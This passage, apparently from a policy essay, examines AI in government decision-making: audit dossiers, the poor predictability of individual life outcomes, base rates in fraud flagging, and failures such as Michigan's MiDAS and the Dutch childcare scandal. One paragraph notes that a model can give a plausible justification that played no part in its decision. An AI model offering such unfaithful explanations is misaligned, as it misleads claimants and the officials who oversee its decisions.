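Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could make government easier to understand, while critics usually say it does the opposite. Expert agencies are already hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow, and the procedures meant to keep them accountable have made them harder to follow. The US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to revise one number in its standard for fine particles in the air, processing 700,000 comments and publishing a 200-page explanation.

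In the past, understanding such a record required scarce experts. With a language model, a legislator's assistant could find out which assumptions drive a cost estimate and how the estimate would change if the agency valued a human life differently. A person refused disability benefits could get an explanation of which medical evidence fell short and what she would need to supply on appeal, instead of a standard letter.

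Caputo attaches three conditions to AI's use in administrative decisions:

1. The agency keeps a "Model and System Dossier" on each system it relies on. It records the system's purpose, training data, error rates for different groups, stress tests, later changes and the officials responsible, and it becomes part of the record that a court can examine.
2. A material change to the model triggers a new process. If retraining makes a disability system rely on medical evidence where it used to rely on work history, claimants need to know, even if the approval rate stays the same. The agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects.
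3. Courts practise "deference to audit". If an agency has tested, documented and monitored its system, and independent auditors have verified this, a court presumes that the technical side of the decision is reasonable. A challenger can still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed.

One weakness of the proposal is that agencies may produce dossiers as defensively as they now produce 200-page explanations. Caputo accepts this, and says the scheme works only if the cost of auditing grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems, since otherwise the dossiers would only add paperwork.

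The explanations also need checking. A model can justify a refusal with a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, and an agency that runs the chatbot explaining its proposals could make them sound better than they are. Caputo would have the system cite evidence that someone can check against the file, and would let people sue over one-sided explanations. These safeguards make AI more useful for scrutiny, but the need for them shows that AI cannot replace outside scrutiny of the agency.

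### When nobody agrees what "better" means

Comparing two decision-makers requires a standard. New York's bail law provided one by telling judges to consider a single outcome, but many discretionary decisions have none. Suppose an agency has one emergency flat and two homeless families. A system might choose the family more likely to keep the tenancy, the family that has waited longer, or the one whose children would suffer more in a shelter. It could do better than the housing officer on one of these aims and worse on another.

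Solove and Matsumi (2024) raise the related objection that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Relying on what an agency can count also changes the decision. If the records show rent arrears but not how a mother copes with her sick child, the arrears will matter more than they did when an officer talked to her.

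The view's defenders concede much of this. Coglianese and Lai say that vague goals such as fairness cannot guide a machine-learning algorithm until someone defines them, for example as favourable outcomes in proportion to each racial group's share of applicants. Someone must also decide, with direction from the legislature and input from the public, how much accuracy to give up to achieve that proportion.

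Caputo argues that AI's role should depend on the type of decision. AI can help most where officials apply fairly definite criteria to many cases, as with benefits and licences. In technical rule-making, it can analyse evidence and make expert judgement easier to check. When a decision depends on values, such as how to weigh privacy against security, Caputo wants AI only to set out the choices and show who would gain or lose. Otherwise officials could present a political choice as a technical result, which Caputo calls "value laundering".

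Language models can apply a vague standard without a mathematical goal, but an agency still has to judge whether their answers are good.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) shows how hard it is to say who decides better. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's ruling fit precedent better. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did roughly the reverse. Readers who think courts should apply the law as it stands will prefer the model, those who want room for mercy may prefer the judges, and a more capable model would not settle their disagreement.

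Defenders can reply that some faults matter whatever the decisions are meant to achieve. An official should not decide the same case differently on Monday and Friday, take a bribe, or leave a claimant waiting a year for an answer, and a machine may do better on all three. If the two Miami judges had similar caseloads, at least one was far from any single standard the law could set. But a program that refused every asylum claim would be perfectly consistent, so the agency still has to decide which refusals would be wrong.

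## Are predictions about people less reliable than other predictions?

A housing officer choosing between two homeless families may want to know which one will keep up the tenancy. Under the first criterion, modelling people, an AI system's prediction about this deserves more suspicion than its forecast of tomorrow's river level. One reason is moral, because a prediction can burden someone for something she has not done. The other is a factual claim, which researchers have tested, that predictions about people are less accurate.

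### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test used data from a study of several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also questioned teachers, visited homes and tested the children's vocabulary and reading. Social scientists had already used the data in more than 750 articles.

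In 2017, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues turned this study into a competition, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave competitors 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, all from the child's first nine years. They also released six outcomes at age 15 for half the families, and competitors had to predict those outcomes for the rest. The six were the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, whether the main carer had been laid off, and whether they had taken job training. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

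They scored each entry on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen, using a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors ÷ the squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

A model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than if the model had guessed the average for every child. At 0.05, it is less than 3 per cent smaller.

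The organisers also entered a simple formula that used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the same outcome (or a similar one) measured at age 9. The best entries beat it only slightly, and many did worse.

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. On every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Nearly every team made poor predictions for the same families, typically those with very high or low grades or those that had been through an eviction or a layoff. These are the families a government would most want to find. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* also points out that R² values are hard to compare between events that differ greatly in frequency, and that 6 per cent of the families in the training data had been through an eviction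 and 21 per cent a layoff.

### Weather forecasts and the idea of skill

Forecasters, some of whom now use AI models, can predict a hurricane's track days ahead well enough for governments to order evacuations. Meteorologists judge such forecasts both by accuracy and by "skill", which is how much a forecast improves on a crude rule such as assuming that tomorrow will be like today. For example, a forecast of "no rain" in a desert is nearly always right but shows no skill.

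Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, applied this idea to the children from the Challenge. They predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. They then compared each model with a formula that used one piece of information picked by a computer. The median gain from the complex model was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the gain was only 0.06.

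A few outcomes were much easier to predict than the rest.

| Outcome at age 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Main carer is married to the child's other parent | 0.63 |
| Child's height | 0.62 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 |

Predicting a child's height is close to physical forecasting, and a formula using only the child's sex and height at age 9 did it as well as the best model. But marriage and income are social facts, and they were predicted almost as accurately as height, presumably because they change slowly. Some physical forecasts are also poor, since nobody can predict the day an earthquake will strike. The evidence therefore supports a narrower criterion than whether a prediction is about people. A system that estimates a household's income next year may be fairly reliable, while one that predicts a teenager's grades or a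 parent's layoff is probably not.

### What this means for reoffending tools

The Challenge did not involve predicting crime, but Salganik and colleagues list criminal justice among the fields where their results should worry policymakers. The limited research on skill in criminal justice predictions supports that concern. By the meteorologists' standard, COMPAS showed almost no skill, since a formula using two pieces of information predicted about as well.

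Cantrell and colleagues give reasons why the tools agencies use might predict better than their own models. Agencies often predict weeks or months ahead instead of six years, and they can train on far more people and adapt the model to one outcome. But official records usually contain less information about each person than a long interview does. Agencies' tools also have to make predictions for a later period than their training data covers, and patterns change. The Public Safety Assessment has a similar difficulty in places unlike those in its training data. Faults in one product, such as the Dutch score OxRec, are little evidence of how well a sound tool could predict.

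Poor accuracy also doesn't settle whether a person or an algorithm should make the prediction. In the New York bail study, the algorithm's simulated choices were better than the judges' decisions, even though it must have been wrong about many individual defendants.

### Whether newer methods change the picture

The Challenge took place in 2017, before large language models, and Cantrell and colleagues also used standard methods. Two attempts from 2026 used newer methods.

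In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the lives of about 65,000 Germans as lists of events, such as starting an apprenticeship, marrying or falling ill, and trained a language model on them. Given someone's history up to a certain point, the model correctly predicted both the next event and the person's age at it 35.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.0 per cent for the best older method. Most of the gain was in timing, since on the event alone the model was right 61.6 per cent of the time and the older method 58.2 per cent. Some events are also easy to guess, such as the end of military service, which almost always follows its start.

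The other attempt gave less encouraging results. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some teams used a survey, and others used official registers covering the whole population in that age group, about six million people, with records of jobs, income, housing and family going back to the 1990s.

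The best model trained on register data correctly predicted 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of those it predicted would have a child did. A language model trained on the same records did slightly worse than an established method based on decision trees. More data would not have helped much, because adding people beyond about 100,000 brought only marginal gains. The top five models all missed the same 21 per cent of new parents.

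The survey model was more accurate than the register model when the researchers tested both on the same people. Much of its advantage came from asking whether the person intends to have a child, which no register records. A formula using only the answer to that question did better than most of the teams' survey models. Even very large sets of government records may leave out what people plan to do.

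Sivak and colleagues also estimated how good a prediction could be. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership and intention mattered, and left conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a model that knew everything except the chance events scored between 0.88 and 0.96 for the register population. The best real model scored 0.59, so chance explains only part of its shortfall. The simulation left out bad luck in relationships, work and health, so the highest possible score is probably lower.

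### Predicting an average and predicting a person

Language models do much better when the question is about a group. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave several models the published plans of economic experiments and asked them to forecast the results, which came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, missed by a median of 0.053 standard deviations. Someone who guessed the average effect from the other papers would have missed by 0.082. A standard deviation measures how widely people's outcomes spread, so these errors are small compared with the differences between individuals. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the actual effects in 70 American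 survey experiments.

An average is easier to predict than one person's outcome because individual luck largely cancels out. A forecaster can predict that a training scheme will raise earnings by 2 per cent on average without knowing which trainees will fall ill or meet a generous employer. A ministry can use such forecasts to choose between two schemes and need not judge any individual trainee.

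How well models predict groups depends on the question, however. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from past experiments. In new experiments, their best model's predictions were 26 per cent closer to the spread of people's answers than before the training. But *Population Fidelity* (2026) tested how well models reproduce the survey answers of different groups, and found that they were more accurate than a baseline that ignored demographics in only 7 of 164 comparisons.

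Predicting one person is harder still. Several research groups have built "digital twins", language models given a real person's answers to some questions so that they can answer new ones as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1 by how close a twin's answer came to the person's.

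| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 |
| Nothing (language model) | 0.734 |
| 14 basic facts, such as age, sex and education | 0.746 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 |

Most of the accuracy in the last figure came from predicting how people in general answer, so an agency that saw only that figure might overestimate how well the twin captured the individual. The correlation between twins and their humans, which measures how well the model distinguishes one person from another, averaged only 0.20. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly finds that models can achieve a low average error on personality questionnaires by giving answers close to the typical one for everyone.

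There is evidence on the other side. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and reached a correlation of 0.59 on held-back questions. Those questions came from the same survey as the twins' background information, so some of them may have resembled it, whereas Peng and colleagues ran new studies. Guessing how someone would answer a question today is also easier than forecasting whether she will be behind on her rent in two years.

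*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata et al., 2026) used data from more than 200,000 participants in psychology experiments. Telling a model a participant's age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results barely changed how well it predicted that person's choices. Training a language model, Centaur, on many such experiments did improve its predictions on kinds of task that were not in its training data. Centaur had learned more about how people choose in general, which is different from learning how a particular claimant will behave.

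### The arithmetic of rare events

A model can distinguish between people fairly well and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, 3 per cent of them wrong, and its model flags 60 per cent of the wrong claims and 10 per cent of the correct ones. It would flag 1,800 wrong claims and 9,700 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
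| Wrong claims | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Correct claims | 9,700 | 87,300 | 97,000 |
| All claims | 11,500 | 88,500 | 100,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 11,500 flagged claims are wrong, or about 16 per cent. For each wrong claim it finds, the agency investigates more than five people who did nothing wrong, and it misses another 1,200 wrong claims. The model is still useful, because only 3 per cent of claims picked at random would be wrong.

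The model's accuracy does not show any of this. It labels 89 per cent of the claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would label 97 per cent correctly. If 30 per cent of the claims were wrong, the same model would flag 25,000 people, and 72 per cent of those flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct when only 3 per cent of claims are wrong, the model could flag no more than about 2 per cent of the correct claims.

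Nobody can judge a fraud model without knowing how common errors in claims are. In the United Kingdom, the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* puts overpayments at 3.3 per cent of benefit spending in 2024–25. The share of claims containing an error may be very different.

### The Universal Credit trial

In 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a machine learning model on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the model helps choose claims for a "targeted case review", and staff decide what happens to each claim. The department keeps some of the model's criteria secret to protect the benefit system.

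The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, says that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. This figure covers reviews in general, so it does not measure how well the new model chooses cases to review. It is also not a rate of fraud, because a payment error may be an honest mistake.

Comparing the 21 per cent with the 16 per cent in the example doesn't show that the reviews are fairly well aimed, because that also depends on the rate among claims chosen at random. In 2023, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias*, the MP Jonathan Djanogly told officials that targeted reviews were finding errors in 30 per cent of claims, the same as random sampling, and asked why the department was paying for the project. An official replied that AI could get a higher hit rate.

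A hit rate of 21 per cent is worse than choosing claims at random if 30 per cent of ordinary claims contain an error, but seven times better if only 3 per cent do. The figures come from different years and may count errors differently, so neither conclusion is safe. The department could find out by reviewing a random sample of claims from the same months as the trial and publishing the sample's error rate alongside the trial's hit rate.

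### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam came closer to a proper test. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city said in the Dutch algorithm register that it would decide after a pilot whether this way of working was better for residents. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what journalists found when they examined the results with the city's help.

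The city trained the model on its own past investigations and first tried it on old applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western nationality. To correct this, the developers gave some training cases more weight, and the gap nearly disappeared.

From June to August 2023 the model screened all new applications. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share finding something wrong, but the number rose and the share barely changed. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. The city shelved the model that November.

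Some of this was avoidable. Investigators had labelled more than half the training cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so the model predicted far too many problems. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and it shows that a correction that works on last year's applicants may fail on this year's.

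Predictions about people can also work well in practice. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* describes a DWP model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. By the department's own estimate, this keeps 715 more cases a month out of arrears. The task suits a model because regular payments produce frequent and recent data, breakdowns soon become apparent, and a family flagged by mistake is offered help, not investigated.

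### How people differ from the weather

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families from the Fragile Families study to find out why the models had failed. They divide the error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the model's error in estimating their average outcome. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error.

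The interviews show where the irreducible error comes from. A boy called Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but got 1.75 because he did his schooling online in the basement that term and played video games there. This happened after the researchers had collected their data. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning, which no survey question covered. Another girl, Hennessey, described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest answer available, when in fact they fought physically.

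Asking more questions would reduce this kind of error but make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 facts in the Challenge had only two possible values, there would be far more combinations than people who have ever lived, so almost nobody would have an exact match for a model to learn from.

Chance and missing measurements affect weather forecasts too, but people, unlike hurricanes, can change their behaviour in response to a prediction. For example, a claimant who learns that frequent changes of address raise her risk score can stop reporting them. To prevent this, the Dutch government kept the SyRI risk model secret, and the DWP keeps some of its criteria confidential.

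The state's actions also produce the data from which the next model learns. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claims and the same error rate of 3 per cent. Last year investigators opened 900 files in the north and found 27 errors, and opened 100 in the south and found 3. A model trained on the list of 30 known errors will rate northern claims as nine times as likely to contain an error. The agency then sends more investigators north, and they find more errors there. An analyst can correct for this by dividing errors by investigations, which gives 3 per cent in both districts. But the correction fails if investigators search northern files more thoroughly, and it is impossible for a district they no longer visit.

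Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes such a "discriminatory loop" in the Dutch system for finding benefit fraud, which adjusted itself with experience and flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The algorithm also had discriminatory features from the start, so the case does not show how much harm the loop did by itself.

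Successful action can also make a model less accurate. If a caseworker rescues a maintenance arrangement that was about to collapse, the records show a family that paid on time. A model retrained on those records may rate similar families as low risk and stop flagging them.

### What would settle the question

A useful test would compare the model, the officials and a simple published formula on the same people. It would use cases from a later year than the training data and check a random sample of people, whatever their score. The agency would then report what share of its flags were right and how common the problem was in the random sample. Courts and child protection agencies cannot take such a sample, so their evidence will stay weaker.

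Amsterdam's experience shows that one good result would not be enough. Sivak and colleagues point out that the Dutch births competition can be repeated with each new group of residents, because the registers are always up to date. Statistics offices could run similar competitions to predict layoffs, evictions or benefit errors, and anyone could see whether newer models were better.

If a model consistently beat the simple formula by a wide margin, the factual case against modelling people would fail for that kind of decision, though the moral case might still hold. If the margin stayed as small as Cantrell and colleagues found, an agency that needed a forecast could use the formula, which the people affected could read and check themselves.

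## Can the harm of a mistake be judged before a system is used?

An agency has to decide how much checking a system's results need, whether the system is a simple formula or a complex model. Canada's questionnaire and the EU's list of high-risk uses base the amount of checking on the harm an error could do, so someone has to estimate that harm before the system is used.

The harm of a mistake is easy to judge in advance when the law limits it and the agency can undo it. A city knows before it installs a speed camera that a wrong notice will cost a driver a fixed sum, which the city can refund. Canada's immigration tools may approve applications but not refuse them, so the most they can do to an honest applicant is make her wait. In both cases officials don't need to foresee every error, because they have limited the harm an error can do.

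Three well-known systems had no such limits. Courts and journalists seldom investigate software that works, so these cases are a skewed sample and cannot show how often estimates are wrong. Two of the systems predate Canada's questionnaire, but all three can still show what a conscientious official would have written on such a form and what she would have left out.

### Michigan's fraud findings

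In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. According to the court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, MiDAS averaged a claimant's income over a three-month quarter and assigned the average to every week in it. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims $300 a week for the other eight. MiDAS would credit her with $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so she would seem to have hidden earnings throughout her claim. Australia's Robodebt scheme used similar averaging.

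The federal court opinions in Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) and FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* describe what followed:

1. The software flagged the claim and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
2. If she did not return it, or chose certain answers, the software recorded a finding of fraud.
3. It sent her a notice, which gave her 30 days to protest.
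4. If she did not protest, the finding became final and she owed the money plus a penalty.
5. Months or years later, the state took her tax refund, garnished her wages or denied her new benefits.

The penalty could be four times the disputed sum. The woman in the example would owe $2,400 in benefits and $9,600 in penalties.

The state used MiDAS to accuse about 40,000 people of fraud in under two years. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that when the state reviewed 22,000 of the findings, 93 per cent did not involve fraud, though some of those people may still have been overpaid by mistake. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). The $20 million settlement covered only people whose assets the state had seized on or after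 9 March 2015, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

An official assessing MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, in 2012 could have accurately recorded that a wrong finding was reversible. A claimant could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative judge, an appeals commission and the state courts. The official would probably have missed how rarely this would help someone who never saw the notice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that MiDAS searched claims up to six years old, so it sent notices to people who had long stopped dealing with the agency. Anyone who missed the notice might first learn of the debt when their tax refund didn't arrive, long after the 30 days for contesting the finding had passed.

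The appeals court, however, held that two supervisors were immune from the lawsuit, partly because the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees that produced fraud findings, and that his advice went "unheeded", according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The agency switched off the automatic findings only in August 2015, after staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often. So an assessor could have predicted much of the harm from the design, without statistics, by checking what happened when a claimant did not reply.

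### The Dutch childcare allowance

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance, usually in advance. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to select applications for an official to check. An assessor could have accurately recorded that the model made no decisions and that wrongly flagging an application led only to an unnecessary check.

Most of the damage came from what the administration did afterwards. It often stopped payments during a check and treated the right to the allowance as all or nothing. A mother who had received €12,000 and could not prove she had paid the last €300 of her own share could have to repay the whole €12,000. If officials also decided she had acted with intent or gross negligence, she lost access to the usual payment plan. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

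The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the outcome "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The state has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000.

The model flagged some families, while others came under suspicion because investigators had targeted their whole childcare agency. The repayment rule made every wrong suspicion expensive, however it arose. An assessor who looked only at the software would have missed this, because neither the repayment rule nor the ban on payment plans was part of it. Even an assessor who studied the law might have assumed that officials would demand only the missing €300.

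### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced a monthly grant of 350 rand in May 2020 for adults with little or no income, and later raised it to 370 rand, about $23. Two automated checks help decide who gets it. One searches government databases for signs of other support, such as a job or student aid. The other uses information from the applicant's bank to check how much money came in that month. Anyone who received more than 624 rand fails the bank check, even if the money was a loan or belonged to someone else.

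Twala (2025), the High Court judge in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, found that the databases were out of date and that both checks excluded eligible people. The groups that brought the case relied on an October 2021 research report, which suggested that the system was wrongly rejecting 35 per cent of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million of 13 million people. The researchers inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, without counting actual mistakes. Their estimate predates the stricter rules of April 2022.

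Those rules made applications online-only and cut the income limit to 350 rand (a legal settlement later led the government to raise it to 624). Between March and April, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the system approved 69 per cent of applications in both months. An official watching the approval rate would have seen no change while more than five million people stopped receiving the grant. Some no longer qualified, and others may have had no smartphone or internet connection, but it is impossible to tell from these figures how many people were in each group.

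On a form like Canada's, the grant could have looked low-risk. The sum was small, the decision covered a short period, and applicants could appeal. But the appeal rules barred new evidence, so a former student still listed in the student aid database could not submit a letter proving that she had left. The government conceded in court that the appeal rules were too narrow.

The bank check might even have escaped assessment under Canada's rules, which exempt programs that only apply clear criteria set out in legislation. Comparing a month's deposits with 624 rand seems to fit that exemption. But Twala ruled that "income" meant regular money from work or investments, so the program had been applying a clear limit to the wrong measure.

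Twala held that the checks were unfair and that the state kept using them to save money, and declared several of the regulations unconstitutional. The social security agency had itself called the bank check a blunt instrument in its reports. If Twala is right, better forecasting would not have prevented the harm, because officials already knew that eligible people were losing out. They would also have been poorly placed to judge how serious the errors were, as officials are in any department that benefits from its mistakes.

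The government appealed, arguing that human review of a system with about 15 million people on it would bring "administrative paralysis", and that applicants the databases wrongly exclude can appeal and have the information corrected, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by late November, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

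### Small sums, poor households and reassuring labels

Each wrong rejection in South Africa, like each wrong parking notice, looks like a small loss, but together the rejections came to about 1.6 billion rand a month if the research estimate was right. Each person's loss also grows over time, because an outdated database entry that blocks one payment will probably block the next, and a year without the grant costs 4,200 rand. The assessor therefore needs to ask how many people the same fault would affect and how long it would last before anyone noticed.

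Harm also depends on the victim's circumstances. Suppose MiDAS wrongly bills two people $12,000 each. One has savings, hires a lawyer and gets the finding overturned. The other misses her rent, loses her flat and files for bankruptcy, and cancelling the debt two years later will not get the flat back. More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy because they could not pay the debts MiDAS assigned them, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). That is roughly one in 40 of those accused, too few to change the typical loss much.

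An agency cannot know each person's finances in advance, but it knows what kind of people it serves. People claim unemployment benefits because they have lost their wages, and South Africans qualify for the grant because they have almost nothing. Officials could estimate what an error would do to the poorest tenth of claimants rather than to the average claimant. This would raise the ratings of most benefit systems, and departments would object to the extra work, but the ratings would match the risk claimants face.

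Finally, a label can put a system in a lower tier than its effects justify. The label "only selects cases for review" was accurate for the Dutch model but left out the debts. Calling a system "not AI" can have the same result. The judge in the Michigan case wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it ran on logic trees. The EU's AI Act does not cover software that only follows rules people have written, so a new system like MiDAS might fall outside the Act, even though it would do just as much damage.

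### Who checks the ratings

Canadian departments and American federal agencies rate their own systems. No one appears to have published a systematic audit of whether they choose the right tier. Individual cases give some reason for doubt. For example, Canada's unemployment insurance department rated its closed recalculations "reversible".

The closest American evidence comes from the lists of AI uses that federal agencies have to compile. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies that had submitted lists had included some incomplete or inaccurate data. This suggests that agencies were not describing their systems carefully enough for an outsider to check the ratings, though it doesn't show that they understated any harm.

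*Towards a Considered Use of AI Technologies in Government* (2023), from Canada's Institute on Governance, reviewed 11 controversial or failed public systems from several countries. Basic technical errors were common, and agencies sometimes changed the rules of a programme to suit the software. The review did not test Canada's published scores. It found that Canadian federal guidance was strong where a system decides about a particular client and weaker elsewhere.

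The Canadian scores would not be difficult to audit. Independent reviewers could rate the same systems from the same documents and compare their levels with the departments'. Anyone could also check how many systems score just below 51 per cent, where the requirement for a human decision begins. A cluster there would suggest that departments adjust their answers to avoid the requirement, though there may be too few published scores to tell.

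### Food stamps and the threat of penalties

American states are now choosing AI systems whose harm nobody has measured. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), or food stamps, helps about 36 million people buy food. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, but a 2025 law will make states with high error rates pay part of the cost from October 2027. According to WLRN's *Increasing SNAP error rates could be good news for Florida (really)* (2026), a state will pay 5 per cent once its error rate reaches 6 per cent, 10 per cent at 8, and 15 per cent at 10. The national rate in 2025 was 10.62 per cent.

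Most of these errors are honest mistakes by claimants or staff. To find them, several states have turned to software:

| State | System | What the state or vendor reports |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | AI review of cases before approval | 17,500 reviews in three months and $150,000 in possible errors |
| Nevada | Risk scores for the whole caseload, about $1 million | $130,000 a month in overpayments found in the first two months |
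| West Virginia | The same product as Nevada, nearly $900,000 | Should be fully running by early 2027 |
| Florida | Machine learning to find and correct wrong decisions, $4 million | Contract signed in September 2026 |

These results count what the systems caught. Michigan has not disclosed how often its tool flags a correct case, and sources disagree on how many reviews produced its $150,000 in savings. Blake credits all 17,500 reviews, which is less than $9 each, while Michigan Public credits about 1,500 of them, which is about $100 each. Nevada says its system has not led to any wrongful denials or delays.

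Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that a caseworker still makes every decision, but caseworkers also made the decisions in the Dutch checks. To judge the harm of a wrong flag, a state has to trace what happens to the family afterward. A caseworker may ask for another payslip, and the family may send it the next day. But if the family has moved, or reads little English, and the state closes the case when no reply comes, the family will lose its benefits over an unanswered letter, as people did under MiDAS. Even if the state pays them two months later, the family will have gone without that money for food in the meantime. At Michigan's pace of about 70,000 reviews a year, each percentage point of false flags puts about 700 households at that risk.

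The penalties make matters worse because the main error rate covers only payments that are too high or too low. The federal government separately measures how often states wrongly refuse eligible families. A caseworker can therefore protect the state's main rate by refusing a doubtful application. A state that judged its new software by that rate could report success even if more families went hungry.

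The pressure is strong even without AI. Arizona officials removed hundreds of thousands of people from the programme in a year and a half, citing the need to lower the error rate. They still expect an error rate of 8 per cent and to lose nearly $150 million in federal money, according to KJZZ's *DES projects Arizona won’t avoid federal penalties caused by SNAP changes* (2026). The number of removals does not show how many of those people were eligible.

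Florida has the opposite incentive for now, because the law delays the payments for states with very high error rates. If its final rate for 2026 is at least 13.33 per cent, the state can put off a bill of about $1 billion. The rate through May was 14.61 per cent, according to WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026). The software did not affect that figure, because the state hired its contractor in September.

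The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked the state for evidence that its tool works, especially on complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English. It also wants to know whether the state obtained federal approval. By publishing an assessment, the state would have answered both questions before the first review.

### The case for assessing anyway

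Defenders of prior assessment can accept all these failures and still support it because an assessment records who judged what. In the Michigan lawsuit, the court could not tell whether Geskey had warned the agency's director, her predecessor or both. If the agency had needed a signed assessment, his objection could have been on file with the name of the person who overruled him. Canada's questionnaire has 106 questions, which is little work for a system that cost Michigan about $50 million.

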